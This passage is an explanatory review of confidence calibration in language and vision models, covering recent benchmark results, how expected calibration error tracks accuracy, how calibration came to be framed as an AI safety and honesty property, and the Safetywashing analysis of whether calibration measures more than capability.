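Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they call this an illustration, not a full survey. Recent evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers, whose tests tend to lag behind the newest models.

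*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some require exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some ask for a particular word in a famous book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several better-calibrated models. Claude Opus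 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence was not universal.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, and stating 82.7% every time would have earned it 0.143. A human volunteer, who could search the internet for one minute per question, was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105, when a constant forecast would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence thus added much more information than the model's did, though one person is a weak baseline.

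A test on open research problems produced much larger errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. After they excluded unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained.

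| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model solved 9 problems, although its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54, and its ECE was 0.51. It ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, but with only nine successes the standard error is about 0.1, and several of the solved problems were closely related. Selecting the problems that the model rated highest probably also exaggerated its overconfidence, because if its estimates contain random errors, the selection will include many problems that it rated too highly. The experiment did not cover problems that the model would have rated below 50%.

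### When ECE mostly reflects accuracy

If a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer, its ECE is exactly 1 minus its accuracy. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness came very close to this, with 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Any gain in accuracy would have lowered its ECE by the same amount without making its confidence more informative.

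The same effect appears when comparing models. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on identifying an image from a description, sometimes after asking questions. Stated confidence often exceeded accuracy. The rank correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.96, so ranking the results from lowest to highest ECE was almost the same as ranking them from most to least accurate. They concluded that ECE added little information about calibration beyond what accuracy already provided in this test. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that among overconfident models, ECE had little relation to accuracy beyond the limit that accuracy places on it.

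Calibration error can fall simply because accuracy rises, especially on difficult benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. If a model stated 95% confidence in every answer, raising its accuracy from 10% to 50% would lower its ECE from 0.85 to 0.45 without changing how it reports confidence. A lower calibration error on such a test is evidence of better-judged confidence only if it falls by more than accuracy rises, or if the confidences also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

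## How calibration came to be presented as a safety property

Calibration began as a way to grade weather forecasts. From 2016, AI safety researchers argued that it could also make AI systems safer, because people can step in before a system makes a harmful mistake if it reports its uncertainty accurately.

### Noticing failure on new data

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) described five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. For one of these problems, distribution shift, they wanted a model that usually performs well on new data and signals when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

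*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives examples of confident errors. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody inspects the case. An autonomous agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity. A robot relies on a trained vision system to check whether its route is clear, and that system may fail silently in an unfamiliar place.

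Amodei and colleagues discussed calibration mainly in a proposed experiment. Speech recognizers trained on clean recordings made many errors on noisy or accented speech and were usually overconfident in those errors. The proposal challenged researchers to train a recognizer on a standard dataset so that it stayed calibrated on such recordings, even if it was inaccurate, without performing worse on the original data. Amodei and colleagues did not claim that a calibrated model is safe. They also warned that asking a person for help may be impossible when time is short.

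### Detecting errors from the softmax

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) cited that paper and called detecting a model's errors "of great concern to AI Safety". Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether softmax confidence could reveal both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the average confidence on the inputs a detector should flag, and the AUROC for telling them apart from normal, correctly classified inputs.

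| Training data | Inputs to flag | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its own misclassified test images | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own misclassified test images | 66% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| News text, labelled by part of speech | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. The digit network assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually assigned real digits even higher confidence. The ranking worked poorly when a network trained on news text was given weblogs, which were closer to its training data than the other unfamiliar inputs were to theirs.

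A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5% of its test images. If an engineer flags its least confident predictions first, about 43% of the flagged predictions are wrong, averaged over the possible cut-offs. That is far better than the 5% expected from random flagging, but more than half of the flags would typically be false alarms.

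*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their method needs only a good ranking, so it is not an argument for calibration itself.

### The car and the doctor

A year later, Guo and colleagues linked calibration to how systems act on a network's confidence. In their examples, when confidence is low, a car falls back on its other sensors and a diagnostic system passes the case to a doctor. The confidence value itself matters in both cases because a program has to decide when it is too low.

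"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) also gives reasons for calibration that have little to do with accidents. People have an intuition for probabilities, so a good confidence estimate can help a user decide whether to trust a network whose reasoning is hard to interpret. Engineers can also combine calibrated outputs with other probabilistic models, such as a language model in speech recognition.

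The driving and medical examples motivate the work, but the experiments of Guo and colleagues tested image and document classifiers. In their dataset of cars, the task is to identify a car's model rather than judge whether the road is clear. Their methods also assume that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Amodei and colleagues worried about what happens when that assumption fails.

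### Research agendas and courses

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave calibration a formal place in the field. The paper divides its research agenda into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It puts calibration under monitoring, which covers identifying hazards and helping a system's operators.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that operators need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. Otherwise, operators may "unduly defer to models and cede too much control". A model should therefore indicate which inputs it can handle, and calibrated probabilities are one way to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues considered calibration harder on data unlike the training data than on typical test data. They also wanted future systems to give conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of event A if event B occurs and 25% if it does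 not, and to attach calibrated confidences to answers of a sentence or a paragraph.

This argument concerns how much control people hand over to machines, which gives calibration a broader purpose than catching single mistakes. The agenda includes no experiment testing whether calibrated probabilities improve operators' decisions to override a model.

Hendrycks also developed a course for the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* lists a lecture on "interpretable uncertainty", again under monitoring. The stated reason is that people and other systems may take catastrophic actions, or fail to take necessary ones, if they cannot tell when to rely on an AI system. A course at the University of Illinois lists uncertainty estimation under AI safety and teaches that neural networks are overconfident.

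The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 11* (2024) puts calibrated prediction under a different heading, "trustworthy machine learning", and cites the 2017 paper to show that modern networks are overconfident. It separates calibration from robustness and begins with the case where the data have not shifted, the easier of the two problems in the 2021 agenda.

### Stated uncertainty as honesty

Some researchers made calibration part of the definition of good behaviour for language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that an honest assistant should give accurate information, be calibrated and express its uncertainty without misleading people.

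Askell and colleagues added that imitating a humble expert's answers is not enough, because the assistant must be honest about its own knowledge. They considered honesty more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so they suggested developers might train calibration on factual claims without human input. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) reports training GPT-3 to state a calibrated confidence alongside its answers.

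Calibration and honesty are different properties. In a narrower sense, a system is honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its internal state clearly separates the 70 it will get right from the 30 it will get wrong. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated but hides from the user which answers are likely to be wrong. A model that faithfully reports its internal estimates is honest but overconfident if those estimates are too high. Hendrycks and colleagues list calibration and honesty as separate problems, although both help people monitor a model.

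### What the safety argument assumes

The safety argument for calibration depends on three premises:

- The confidence reflects the chance of error.
- A person or program acts on low confidence and has a safer alternative.
- The inputs in use resemble those on which someone checked the confidence.

Good evidence shows that, after temperature scaling, a network's confidence can reflect its chance of error on familiar data, at least on average. The average can still hide large calibration errors on particular kinds of input, as with the photographs taken by day and by night.

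The system around the model determines whether anyone acts on the score. A program can apply a threshold reliably, but the advice experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues showed that people respond less predictably. None of the texts above reports a trial in which better calibration prevented accidents.

The assumption that inputs stay familiar has the least support. In the earlier example, a temperature fitted in clear weather left a network 84% confident in fog, where it was right only 70% of the time. If the car hands over control only when confidence falls below 80%, it keeps control in fog, where the network is wrong almost twice as often as its confidence implies. Tests on corrupted images showed the same kind of failure. The argument is therefore weakest for unfamiliar inputs, the situation that first led Amodei and colleagues to make it.

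### Does calibration measure more than capability?

Even a useful safety property may need no special research if it improves whenever models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this possibility for many safety benchmarks. They use the title word for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put the scores on a common scale.
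2. Find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the capabilities scores and the results on a safety benchmark, with higher results meaning safer.

The capabilities score accounted for 71% of the variation in how 26 language models tuned for conversation performed on 12 ability tests. Ren and colleagues regard a correlation below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability.

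For calibration, they used a simpler comparison, correlating each measure with accuracy on the same dataset. The language models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 44 image models classified ImageNet photographs. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is like the ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, MMLU | Correlation with accuracy, ImageNet |
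|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Temperature scaling did not change these results significantly. For 27 base language models, the correlation was 2.5% for RMS calibration error and 98.6% for the Brier score.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence, while another is right 70% of the time and always states 70%. Counting only the confidence in the predicted answer, the first has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the second 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues therefore accept the Brier score for comparing corrections of a single model, but call it highly misleading for comparing different models. They recommend RMS calibration error for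 both purposes.

The drawback of that recommendation is that RMS calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the doctor and the car both need that separation. A safety evaluation that uses RMS calibration error therefore also needs a measure of ranking, such as the AUROC.

### Objections to the correlation test

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the paper, one reader pointed out that correlation does not show how much a benchmark score changes. If scores hardly differ between weak and strong models, nobody can use them to advertise a new model as a great advance, however high the correlation. A co-author of the paper largely agreed, and said that variation in scores would have made the point more clearly.

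Another reader argued that the correlations describe past model releases more than the benchmarks. Newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety work, which would create a correlation even if capability did not cause the improvement. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. An author replied that the correlations do not show a causal or intrinsic link and may not hold for later models, but are a practical starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow.

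In the tests by Wang and Rambow described earlier, the more accurate models almost always had the lower ECE. Calibration measures that leave out refinement therefore do not always give the low correlations that Ren and colleagues found, and the result depends on which models are tested.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same sensitivity in a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone. The correlation with accuracy on safe records was 0.85 for the first nine models tested. They did not test calibration, but their results support stating the exact measure and set of models alongside any claim that a safety score is independent of capability.

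### Current use by developers

Calibration is better established in research agendas than in public reports on new models. OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4, but the more recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contained none. Developers may still measure calibration without publishing the results.

Common safety tests for AI agents also don't measure calibration. The four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited score whether a model recognizes unsafe behaviour, resists instructions planted by an attacker, or carries out harmful tasks, but none compares the model's stated probabilities with how often it is right.

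Companies use recalibration in their products, as Meta does with MCGrad, but Meta's reported deployment results concern predictive performance, not preventing accidents. The texts that present calibration as a safety property also set no standard that a developer could fail. Askell and colleagues include calibration in their definition of honesty without specifying a maximum error, and the 2021 agenda treats it as a research problem. These sources do not establish what regulators or standards bodies require.
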